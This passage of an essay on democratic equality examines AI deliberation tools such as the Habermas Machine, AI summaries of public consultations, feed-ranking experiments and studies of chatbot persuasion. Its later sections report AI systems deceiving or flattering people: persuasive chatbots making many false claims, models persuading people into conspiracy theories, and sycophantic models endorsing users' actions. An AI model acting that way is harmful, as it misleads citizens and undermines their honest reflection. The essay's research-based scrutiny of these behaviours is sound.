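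2. Others may ignore or exclude a person only on demonstrated grounds that the person can't communicate competently or won't discuss fairly.
3. Anyone they exclude must have a reasonable opportunity to show otherwise and win back a place in the conversation.

A city's online forum would break all three rules if its software permanently banned residents for a single swear word. Residents would not get the benefit of the doubt, one swear word doesn't show that someone refuses to discuss fairly, and a permanent ban gives them no chance to return. A moderator would follow all three rules by suspending a man for shouting down four speakers and letting him return the next month.

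The older ideal of deliberation expected people to reason their way to a consensus. *Enhancing Deliberation with Digital Democratic Innovations* (Mikhaylovskaya, 2024) describes evidence that people who sincerely try to be open-minded can hear the same arguments and still reach different conclusions, partly because of interests they don't notice in themselves. Mikhaylovskaya prefers a looser ideal, which the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and colleagues proposed in 2010. It allows people to pursue their own interests and settle for a compromise, provided they justify their positions to each other. Others object that people who compromise give up the search for an answer that everyone could reasonably accept. The looser ideal is still enough for democratic equality, because Anderson requires people to listen and respond, which they can do without agreeing.

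### Equal opportunity or equal influence

Deliberation is bound to make some people more influential than others. Méndez imagines three campers who want to build a shelter before a storm. One proposes tying their tarpaulin to the surrounding branches, and another, a rock climber, proposes stretching it between two poles. The third, an engineer, judges that the climber's plan will stop rain from pooling and votes for it, so the climber wins two to one. Méndez treats such persuasion as giving the persuader extra votes. If equality required everyone to have the same actual influence, the campers would have to stop listening to each other.

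The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson concluded in 1997 that deliberation requires equal *opportunity* for political influence. Peter quotes the two parts of this requirement. First, differences between people must not give anyone an unfair advantage, so participation has to be voluntary and free from coercion. Second, these differences must not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage, so each citizen needs "the personal resources to participate effectively".

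Most political philosophers agree that people should have equal opportunity for political influence, rather than equal influence. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, reviews two of their arguments. One is that political power is an ability, which people have whether or not they use it. The other comes from Harry Brighouse, who imagines Julian, who is enthusiastic about public life, and Sandy, who would rather develop his psychic talents. Julian ends up with more influence, but it's hard to see why Sandy should complain.

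Wodak disagrees, pointing to a 1962 Australian law that gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections but not the duty to vote that other citizens had. The minister responsible said it would show the world that they enjoyed "complete political equality". Wodak cites historians who say legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment but feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters were seen to affect an election. Overall turnout stayed at roughly 95% until the exemption ended in 1983, and many accounts put First Nations turnout significantly lower. Wodak argues that the law gave these citizens as much opportunity for influence as anyone else but less influence, and that it made them less equal politically.

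Wodak argues that racism was not the only thing wrong with the law. If the state had chosen the exempt citizens by lottery, Wodak says, they would still have had a complaint, because as a group they would have counted for less. A defender of equal opportunity might reply that the exemption did reduce people's opportunities, since it gave officials less reason to enrol them or put polling stations near them. That is plausible, but it makes "opportunity" cover much of what Wodak means by influence.

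The disagreement matters less for deliberation than for elections. Wodak accepts that passionate and persuasive citizens will have more influence outside voting, and requires less of the state there. Equal opportunity is therefore a reasonable standard for deliberation, but actual influence is still useful evidence of whether opportunity is equal. If tenants speak at every housing meeting for ten years and never change a decision, either all their arguments were bad or they never had an equal opportunity.

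Anderson's standard is different again. Beyond the vote, she mostly asks whether people have enough to stand as equals. A newspaper columnist has far more chances to persuade the public than a bus driver does. Knight and Johnson's principle makes that gap suspect in itself. On Anderson's view, the gap is acceptable if the driver can get a proper hearing when the council proposes to cut his route, and if the columnist's employer hasn't bought control of the council.

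### Schooling, time and money

Suppose the council holds a public hearing about that route at two o'clock on a Tuesday. Anyone may speak for three minutes, and the chair treats everyone courteously. A developer who wants the bus depot's land sends a lawyer with a traffic study. A nurse who depends on the bus is at work and can't attend. A cleaner attends, but she can't follow the council's report and doesn't realise that the decision depends on the subsidy per passenger. Nobody breaks a rule, but the developer still has by far the best chance of getting what he wants.

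Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *Position* that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and leave out many working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers.

Peter lists three capacities that Knight and Johnson think equal opportunity presupposes. The first is the capacity to form authentic preferences. People in bad conditions often learn to want less, so a tenant who has lived with damp for twenty years may not think to ask for a dry flat. The second is the ability to use cultural resources effectively, which matters because members of a minority may have to make their case in the majority's language and style. The third, which Knight and Johnson consider the most important, is basic cognitive skill. They cite research suggesting that childhood poverty can weaken people's intellectual capacities as adults. They conclude that a society must limit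 social and economic inequality if its members are to deliberate as equals.

Money can also affect a discussion without anyone mentioning it. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen argues that firms able to move their investments elsewhere at little cost probably won't accept the discipline of reasoned debate about labour standards. Everyone knows that the firm can leave if it loses the argument, and dividing speaking time more evenly doesn't change that.

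Peter sees a dilemma in the demand for effective equality. If a society guarantees only general means, such as rights and a basic income, some people won't be able to use them and will lose out in debate. If it guarantees people the abilities they need, someone must decide in advance which abilities matter and how to provide them, although citizens ought to debate such questions. For example, a minority might think the school curriculum is biased against its culture, but the curriculum becomes harder to challenge if it is already a condition of taking part in debate. Peter therefore sees some advantage in guaranteeing general means.

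Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, theorists of deliberation, suggest treating all these conditions as provisional, so that citizens can reopen them. Peter calls this wider view of what people may debate the only plausible one. Treating the conditions as provisional helps with the curriculum, but people who lack a voice now are badly placed to reopen anything. Some guarantees also need very little prior debate. For example, a resident who can't read the council's notice can't object to it, whatever anyone thinks about the history syllabus.

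### The concepts people bring to a discussion

People come to a discussion with shared concepts and familiar ways of describing problems. Pottle (2024), in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (American Political Science Review), argues that these often favour advantaged groups. If they do, a perfectly fair exchange of reasons will favour those groups too, even if everyone has equal schooling, time and money.

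Pottle draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguishes two ways of wronging a speaker. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe her less because they are prejudiced against people like her. In hermeneutic injustice, people lack the concepts to make sense of her experience because people like her had little part in creating shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example of this is sexual harassment, which many women endured before it had a name. Polite listeners can correct testimonial injustice, but they may still lack the concepts to understand what the speaker is describing.

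Pottle's main example is punishment. Support for the death penalty has fallen in the United States, and researchers attribute this to the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. That argument doesn't challenge the assumption that guilty people deserve to suffer for what they did. A former prisoner who wants to argue for rehabilitation must first get listeners to notice this assumption. Prisoners have had little chance to influence it because prison cuts them off from public debate. Even with a respectful audience, the former prisoner may persuade fewer people and have to speak in terms that leave out much of what happened to him.

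Pottle thinks the spread of such concepts from person to person can't explain how millions of strangers come to share them, so better conversations may not be enough to improve them. People also get these concepts from news, entertainment, political campaigns and social media. American news companies have commercial reasons to favour some audiences. Advertisers want high-income customers, and people who pay for online news tend to be wealthy and white. Publishers write for the largest and most uniform group in their market. Low pay and insecure work make it harder to recruit and keep journalists from disadvantaged groups.

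Pottle cites research showing that television news overrepresents Black Americans in its crime coverage. Frequent viewers of local news are more likely to hold false beliefs about how much crime there is and who commits it. People who already fear crime may watch more of this news, so the coverage may not account for the whole difference.

Some theorists would compensate within the discussion, for example by letting disadvantaged people speak first or giving their judgements more weight. Pottle supports some such measures, including letting members of a group talk among themselves before joining a mixed discussion. But he doubts they are enough, because listeners tend to fit new claims into the assumptions they already have. He would also change the institutions that supply people's concepts, through grants for non-profit news, tax credits for local newsrooms and help with journalists' student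 loans, without the government judging the content.

Pottle argues persuasively that fair rules can't make up for everything that happened before a discussion started. It is harder to tell whether a common belief reflects exclusion or conviction. Many people, probably including some prisoners, believe in retribution after thinking about it carefully. Pottle doesn't ask anyone to give up that belief, and he accepts that all concepts highlight some things and hide others. He objects only when some groups have systematically less chance to question and revise them. But nobody can observe what Americans would think about punishment if prisoners had always had that chance. It is easier to check who reports the news, whom reporters interview and which neighbourhoods they visit only after a crime.

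### How the Habermas Machine works

Software that drafts a group's common position is a hard test for these ideas. It can give everyone the same space, regardless of who is rich or loud, but it also determines the wording. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024.

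The system combines two language models. One writes statements, and the other predicts how much each person will like them. A session goes through these steps:

1. The members of a small group receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each writes an opinion in private.
2. The first model uses all the opinions to draft a batch of statements that might express the group's common ground.
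3. The second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to find the strongest drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and then each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The first model uses the opinions and criticisms to write revised statements, which go through the same ranking before the members make a final choice.

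The study involved 5,734 participants. In one experiment, the researchers picked a member of each group at random to act as mediator and write a statement. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. They often changed their views afterwards and moved closer together. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members demographically matched the UK population.

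A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the machine was compared with an untrained member of the public. The result suggests that software can write a decent group statement cheaply. It is much weaker evidence that software could replace an experienced mediator, who can also notice that someone has gone quiet and ask why.

The 2025 trials that Enríquez and colleagues review mostly gave AI smaller tasks. On one discussion platform, a tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion, without making them feel less independent. In another study, participants who saw accurate charts of what others believed reached more agreement across party lines. Enríquez and colleagues prefer tools like these, which help people find agreement among human-written positions, to tools that generate a consensus statement. They worry that generated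 statements may replace deliberation. They also acknowledge that although such tools can work in carefully designed settings, the evidence doesn't show that they already work reliably elsewhere.

### Agreement without a conversation

Members of a Habermas Machine session don't talk to each other, but write to a computer and judge its drafts. Two members might both accept the statement that 16-year-olds have a stake in the country's future and should be able to vote, one because he thinks teenagers are mature enough and the other because he expects them to vote for his party. In a discussion on Cohen's terms, the second would have to give the others a reason they could accept, but here he only has to approve the text. Everyone can therefore accept a statement without having reasoned together.

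The name "Habermas Machine" is also slightly misleading. Habermas held that people who argue seriously must assume that good reasons could in principle persuade everyone, but it doesn't follow that they should aim to agree on a text. Two opponents may keep their opinions but understand much better what divides them, and the machine would have no way to count that as a success.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that most AI platforms for citizens offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". The Habermas Machine is better in one respect, because members can criticise drafts that contain other people's points, and their criticism can change the next version. People who would never interrupt a confident neighbour may contribute more this way than at a meeting.

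But Anderson requires that *others* recognise a duty to listen and respond. If a tenant explains what it's like to live with damp, and a model turns her words into half a sentence about housing quality, no landlord has had to answer her. The designers could come closer to the standard by letting members read and reply to each other's opinions before the model drafts the statement. This would take longer, and some members would probably dominate the replies, but the statement would record an actual discussion.

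Participants in the machine's experiments also didn't choose what to discuss. A language model generated the questions from a small set of examples of potentially divisive topics. This is sensible for a study, but outside the laboratory it would raise Pottle's problem in a new form. A model can easily generate a question about whether burglars should get longer sentences, because people have argued about that for generations, but it is less likely to generate one about a grievance that has no familiar name yet. Participants in a public version would need a way to add questions and to reject the wording of existing ones.

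### Whether minority views survive

Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording of the statements and found that successful ones included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported some supporting evidence from an earlier system in the same research programme. When they secretly left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to reject the statement. The system was therefore using what individuals wrote, rather than producing bland text that anyone would accept.

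The rule for choosing between drafts also affects how well a minority does. Suppose the second model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each of five members will approve of two draft statements.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Statement B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs by counting how many people prefer each. Three members prefer A, so A wins, even though members 4 and 5 strongly dislike it. A rule that chose the highest average or protected the least satisfied member would select B. The round of criticism gives members 4 and 5 a chance to improve A, but they start from a text they dislike. Choosing a voting rule, like choosing the cut-off for a risk score, is a judgement about what people owe one another, and the participants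 should know which rule the designers chose.

Minorities face greater risks when software summarises thousands of contributions. A 2025 study by Zhu and others, reported by Enríquez and colleagues, found that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan. If only 200 comments describe the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may group those 200 under "community impact" or leave them out.

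Human readers can miss the same comments. An official who reads 20 of the 10,000 at random has about a 67% chance of seeing none of the 200, because 0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67. An official who reads 100 still has about a 13% chance. The software should therefore be judged against what busy officials would actually do, as with child welfare tools. Weinberg proposes that public bodies should not use a tool unless independent tests show that it protects rare and dissenting contributions about as well as human summarisers do. That is a good minimum, but the tests should compare the tool with people who read every comment, because an official who skims 20 sets too low a standard.

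Minority views don't all need the same amount of space. The 200 comments might be copies of one campaign letter or rest on a mistake about the bus timetable. Even then, Anderson's rules entitle the residents to the benefit of the doubt and a reply. One accurate sentence that leads the council to answer their concern treats them better than three paragraphs that nobody reads.

### Deliberation for thousands

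Without software, only a few people can deliberate in any depth. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, typically have between 50 and 200 members. If a country with 50 million adults held one assembly of 150 people every year, each adult would have a 3 in a million chance of a place each time. A fair lottery would make these opportunities equal, but almost no one would ever take part.

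Enríquez and colleagues think AI could extend deliberation to far more people because each additional participant costs little. It can be used to prompt people to reflect on their first reactions, group thousands of comments by theme, and moderate many discussions at once. It can also translate comments and put technical documents into plain language. People could contribute at times that fit their work schedules. These uses of AI address some of the disadvantages that Knight and Johnson describe. Mikhaylovskaya considers greater equality among participants the main benefit of online deliberation. She wants AI to assist human facilitators, who can't always counteract differences in power by themselves.

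Some practical experience supports this. Weinberg reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed use of land. Companies have tried similar methods to gather public input into how their own models behave. But language models have biases. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that the values the models express are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A model that helps an immigrant state her view more clearly might therefore also make it more conventional.

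Weinberg argues that technology is no longer the main obstacle because tools for large-scale deliberation already exist. Governments lack staff who can judge these tools, contracts that let them inspect how the software works, and agreed standards for its use. As a result, unelected private suppliers decide which comments appear first and what counts as relevant. Speed is also a problem, because an office with a deadline could use a model to turn 50,000 responses into a report in two days, leaving officials and participants no time to think about what anyone said.

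In another of Weinberg's examples, a state receives 15,000 responses on health care in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses are about undocumented residents, but the summary places them under "access and affordability". People were also divided over whether to put rural clinics or city hospitals first, but the summary reports agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure", a phrase everyone can accept because it doesn't specify what to build.

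Checking such a summary would take less work than one might expect from the number of responses. If the average response is 200 words long, the 15,000 responses contain 3 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read them all in 200 hours, or five working weeks, and a team of ten who knew the languages could do it in half a week. Sorting the responses would take longer, and a consultation with a million responses would need software. But for many local and regional decisions, officials could use a model to organise the responses and still have people read all of them.

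Political influence also requires a response from someone with power. Enríquez and colleagues want to keep language models away from formal decisions and use them mainly to improve the public discussion around those decisions. This protects a vote from faulty software, but it could leave thousands of people deliberating with no effect on what the government does. Weinberg suggests that organisers publish a record of which proposals officials adopted or rejected. That would let participants see whether officials had used their work, though only an obligation to give reasons would make officials answer them.

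Weinberg would also show participants how the software classified their comments and let them correct the summary before it reaches decision-makers. This comes close to Anderson's third rule, since it gives people whom the software has misrepresented a way to rejoin the discussion. Checking their objections would require staff. If 5% of the 15,000 respondents objected and each objection took ten minutes to check, one official would need about three weeks. A government that buys the software but doesn't pay for this work saves money at the expense of the people its summary misrepresents.

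## The argument that technology must support critical reflection

A fair hearing is worth less to someone who has had no chance to work out what she thinks. If a resident at a council meeting repeats what a chatbot told her, the council may listen politely but learn little about her own view.

Critical reflection means examining one's own beliefs, aims and circumstances, and being able to revise them for reasons one accepts. The argument for judging technology by its effect on reflection has four premises:

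1. Equal citizens must be able to form and revise their own judgments.
2. That ability depends on certain conditions, including knowledge of one's options, exposure to reasons, time, and confidence in one's own thinking.
3. Technology can build up these conditions or wear them down.
4. Citizens owe these conditions to everyone.

If the premises are true, a system that erodes the conditions for critical reflection wrongs people as citizens, even if they enjoy using it. *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* explains how both can happen at once. Many people want AI services because they benefit from them, while the harm to the political community may appear only in aggregate, as the result of behaviour that is rational or fun for each person. Someone who lets an app choose her news may lose very little. But if most of her town uses the same app and it leaves out local politics, few people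 will notice when the council cuts bus services.

Anderson supports the first premise in a footnote, where she writes that egalitarians reject any theory on which a lower type of human can only follow moral commands and a higher type issues them. This is a claim about people's standing, so it doesn't require everyone to reason equally well. But a government that secretly steered half its citizens because it thought them unfit to judge for themselves would treat them as the lower type. Anderson's list of guaranteed capabilities also includes knowledge of one's options and the self-confidence to think for oneself. This supports much of the second premise, and it supports the fourth because the capabilities are guaranteed to everyone.

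However, Anderson guarantees people only enough to stand as equals, and one misleading search result will hardly push an educated adult below that level. A critic needs evidence that a system leaves people short of something they need as citizens to show that it wrongs them in her sense. An immigrant who learns about her new country through a single app is in more danger than a journalist who uses the same app alongside ten other sources.

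### Weak and strong versions

The argument can support a weak or a strong demand. On the weak version, a system must not undermine reflection, for instance by deceiving users or hiding options from them. On the strong version, it must actively support reflection, perhaps by showing users the best case against their own view. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about rent control. The chatbot must not invent a study under either version, but under the strong one it might also have to explain why economists and tenants' groups often disagree, even if she asked only for arguments in favour.

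The weak version needs some limit, because nearly every useful tool lets people stop practising something. Calculators have probably made many people worse at long division. Anderson's example of card-playing helps set that limit, since citizens owe one another only the skills that equal standing requires. People who lose the habit of long division can still question a budget if they have a calculator, but losing the habit of asking where a figure came from might stop them from doing so.

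The strong version raises the question of who must support critical reflection. Simons and Frankel argue that an institution's duties depend on its role. On that view, a company would have to support reflection if a school gave its chatbot to pupils, while the maker of a photo-editing app would only have to avoid undermining it.

In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) make a much stronger demand. They want developers to build four civic concepts into language models: role, responsibility, relationship and purpose. In their example, a student asks a chatbot what to do about a fight at school, a teacher asks how to document it, and a headteacher asks which punishments the rules allow. Ceresa and Ceresa worry that a model may answer all three fluently but blur their different responsibilities, treating the school's policy as optional advice.

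One study tested three models by looking for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty and civic role, then measuring how closely each model's activity matched those patterns when it read ordinary scenarios. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored −0.047. A newer model scored 0.905 for honesty but no better on the civic concepts.

This is thin evidence for such a large demand. The models were small and already old by 2026, and the scores measure what happens inside a model, not how it affects the people who use it. It is also unclear whether more attention to roles would help people reflect. A woman whose family expects her to give up her job to look after a relative may need to question that role, and a chatbot that kept reminding her of the role's responsibilities would make this harder. People also need to be able to question the public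 roles that Ceresa and Ceresa have in mind, such as teacher and citizen.

### Black on free time and knowledge

In *AI and Democratic Equality*, Black (2025) develops two of the conditions further. Anderson doesn't specify which resources people need for full political participation, so Black adds free time and "epistemic resources", meaning anything that helps people know that something is true or how to do something.

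The philosopher Julie Rose treats free time as a resource separate from money. A rich person can't pay someone else to vote for her, so wealth can't make up for having no time to vote. Black builds on this, arguing that time isn't really free if a powerful organisation is watching. Over half of American workers have no legal protection against being fired for political views they express outside work. A warehouse worker may have every evening to herself, but if her manager reads her posts, she can't safely use that time to argue about politics. Black concludes that a fair distribution of free time must include time without systematic surveillance.

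The second part of the argument connects knowledge to political power. A person needs control over how she forms and revises her beliefs in order to represent herself politically. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this control epistemic agency. Authoritarian governments weaken it by banning books. Black thinks large technology companies also weaken it, through what Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, an economic order that uses records of human behaviour as free raw material. The companies know a great deal about their users, who know very little about what the companies collect or how they use it. The companies also choose what to show people based on what will hold their attention, not on whether it is true. Black concludes that both free time and knowledge are unfairly distributed.

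The warehouse worker case is convincing even if no one loses a job. People often need to try out a half-formed opinion before they know whether they believe it, and they are less likely to do so if they might lose their income for it. Anderson makes the related point that people need private space because many relationships can't survive constant scrutiny by others.

Black's comparison between companies and users is less successful. Black describes a "disparity of free time" between them, because the companies watch users but escape public scrutiny themselves. But a company doesn't have free time to reflect, and publishing its algorithms would not give the warehouse worker any more time. The complaint is really about power, because a company that can watch people, influence what they see and refuse to explain itself has a kind of control over them that they don't have over it. Someone who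 values democratic equality can object to that control without calling it a shortage of time.

Black also discusses automated accounts that spread propaganda. Some flood a discussion with support for one side, and others bury a post under hostile replies. A person who sees four hundred angry replies to her post may conclude that almost nobody agrees with her, even though one person wrote them all. The replies can weaken her confidence as well as mislead her about what others think.

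Black tentatively proposes more transparency, publicly funded training in how the technology works, and a public say in its design. Black also suggests, following Benn and Lazar, that institutions with recognised authority might control the flow of information according to what is true. This last proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a public body that decided what people saw would have the kind of control over their beliefs that Black criticises. Citizens would also need some way to find out when that body was wrong.

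### What experiments with social media feeds found

Black assumes that a feed can influence what people believe. Earlier evidence for this was weak. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on their political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could observe what happened when people switched the algorithm on as well as off.

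Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's views in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On a combined measure of political attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People on the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. This may be why the Meta study found no such effect.

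A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that anyone reflected less. Someone who changes her mind about the war in Ukraine after meeting a new argument may have reflected more than before. The content of the feeds is more relevant to the argument. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed. Users also found the algorithmic feed more engaging, so a company that looked only at use would have counted it as an improvement.

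The study covered only one platform in one year, and it relied on most participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The activists' accounts later influenced users partly because users had decided to follow them. Those decisions may have been thoughtful, though the feed had affected which accounts people came across.

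Other researchers have tried to improve feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that used a language model to find political posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and changed how prominently they appeared. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that showing fewer such posts for ten days narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

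Stray and colleagues ran a larger test around the 2024 American election. They used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. Another favoured posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and ranked insults and outrage lower. Across all five, the gap in feelings between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points. On the main index of hostility between parties, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

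The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other users chose to post. But it might be smaller among people who would never install such an extension.

The results for news are discouraging for the strong version of the argument. Adding news reduced hostility slightly, but it didn't measurably increase knowledge of the news, and it made people report somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Reflection requires exposure to good information, but people also have to read it, and these users may not have wanted to. The commercial cost looks manageable, since the alternatives reduced time spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and increased time spent on X by about 19 seconds.

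### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer people's objections as well as affect what they see. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes conversations with chatbots persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

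Personal information about the participant made little difference, adding less than half a point on average. That should reduce the worry, which Black shares, that AI persuades mainly by exploiting detailed knowledge of each person. A campaign could still use personal data to decide whom to contact, which the experiment didn't test. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

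Many of the claims presented as facts were wrong, so this is less encouraging for reflection than it sounds. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. An average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one.

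The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that make many claims apparently get more of them wrong, and the number of claims persuades people. A developer could therefore try to make a persuasive chatbot more truthful without making it less persuasive, but would have no commercial reason to do so if listeners can't tell the difference.

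Later evidence suggests that people mostly can't tell when they are being misled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

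The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. A participant who took two minutes to check each claim would need well over an hour to check them all.

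This is the most direct evidence that technology can weaken a condition of reflection, because people were persuaded faster than anyone could examine the reasons. It still doesn't show that they reflected less than they would have with a slower partner. They may simply have heard more arguments, including one that suited them. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

The shift in attitudes that AI produced also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is fairly reassuring about public opinion over a decade, but less so about a chatbot that contacts voters the day before an election. The participants in both projects had also agreed to take part in paid research, and few people may otherwise choose to spend fifteen minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot.

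### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The same abilities can help people give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so she would still lean towards the theory but with more doubt.

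The exact figures now need some caution because the study's public data archive, *Data from* (2024), gained a set of correction files in September 2026. Its summary now refers to 2,044 believers in the main analyses. But other experiments support the general finding. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting a machine more than a person.

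These conversations can also work within days of an event, when there is less settled evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views about a recent event. One involved 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other involved 1,042 people after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the model reduced those beliefs, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else. One to two months later, participants were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories in some analyses but not in others, so it isn't clear that they had become more critical in general.

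This supports the third premise, that technology can strengthen the conditions for reflection as well as weaken them. But a fall in false belief doesn't necessarily mean better reflection. A person might change her mind because she has weighed the evidence, or she might give in because the chatbot always has another answer. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the opposite result in its title. If conversation with a model can lead people both out of conspiracy theories and into them, the effect depends heavily on how the model is instructed.

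### Flattery and mental effort

A chatbot can also weaken reflection just by agreeing with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

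This comes closest to the case the argument is about, in which a system pleases people as users but makes them worse at examining themselves. The experiments measured intentions, though, and a person who feels vindicated may still apologise later. The conflicts were also private. They matter to democratic equality if the habit carries over to politics, where citizens have to consider that the other side may have a point, and the experiments don't show that it does.

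The evidence about mental effort is weaker. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. That fits the premise that self-confidence matters. But people may both think less about easy tasks and trust AI more with them, and a survey can't show whether the confidence or the change in thinking came first. Workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it together.

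Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many in it struggled to quote from essays they had just written. These results support few conclusions about citizenship, because the groups were small, only 18 people came back for the final session, and less brain activity may just mean that a task has become easier. Still, someone who can't remember what she wrote about a political question will find it hard to defend or reconsider it.

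### Trust and good reasons

Some critics will say the argument overrates independent thinking, because people rely on others for almost everything they know. A patient who questions every line of her prescription is probably less wise than one who picks a good doctor and follows the advice. If a chatbot is more reliable on pensions than its user is, deferring to it might be the most reasonable thing she can do.

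That is true, and a plausible version of the argument has to allow for it. Reflection includes deciding whom to trust and noticing when they no longer deserve it. The patient can ask for a second opinion, and she may hear from friends that the doctor made mistakes. Trust is useful only if it goes mainly to sources that deserve it, so the findings on persuasion are worrying because people's impressions of honesty had little to do with whether what they heard was true. Since listeners can't be expected to check 37 claims in 14 minutes, much of the responsibility for accuracy must fall on the people who build and deploy the chatbot.

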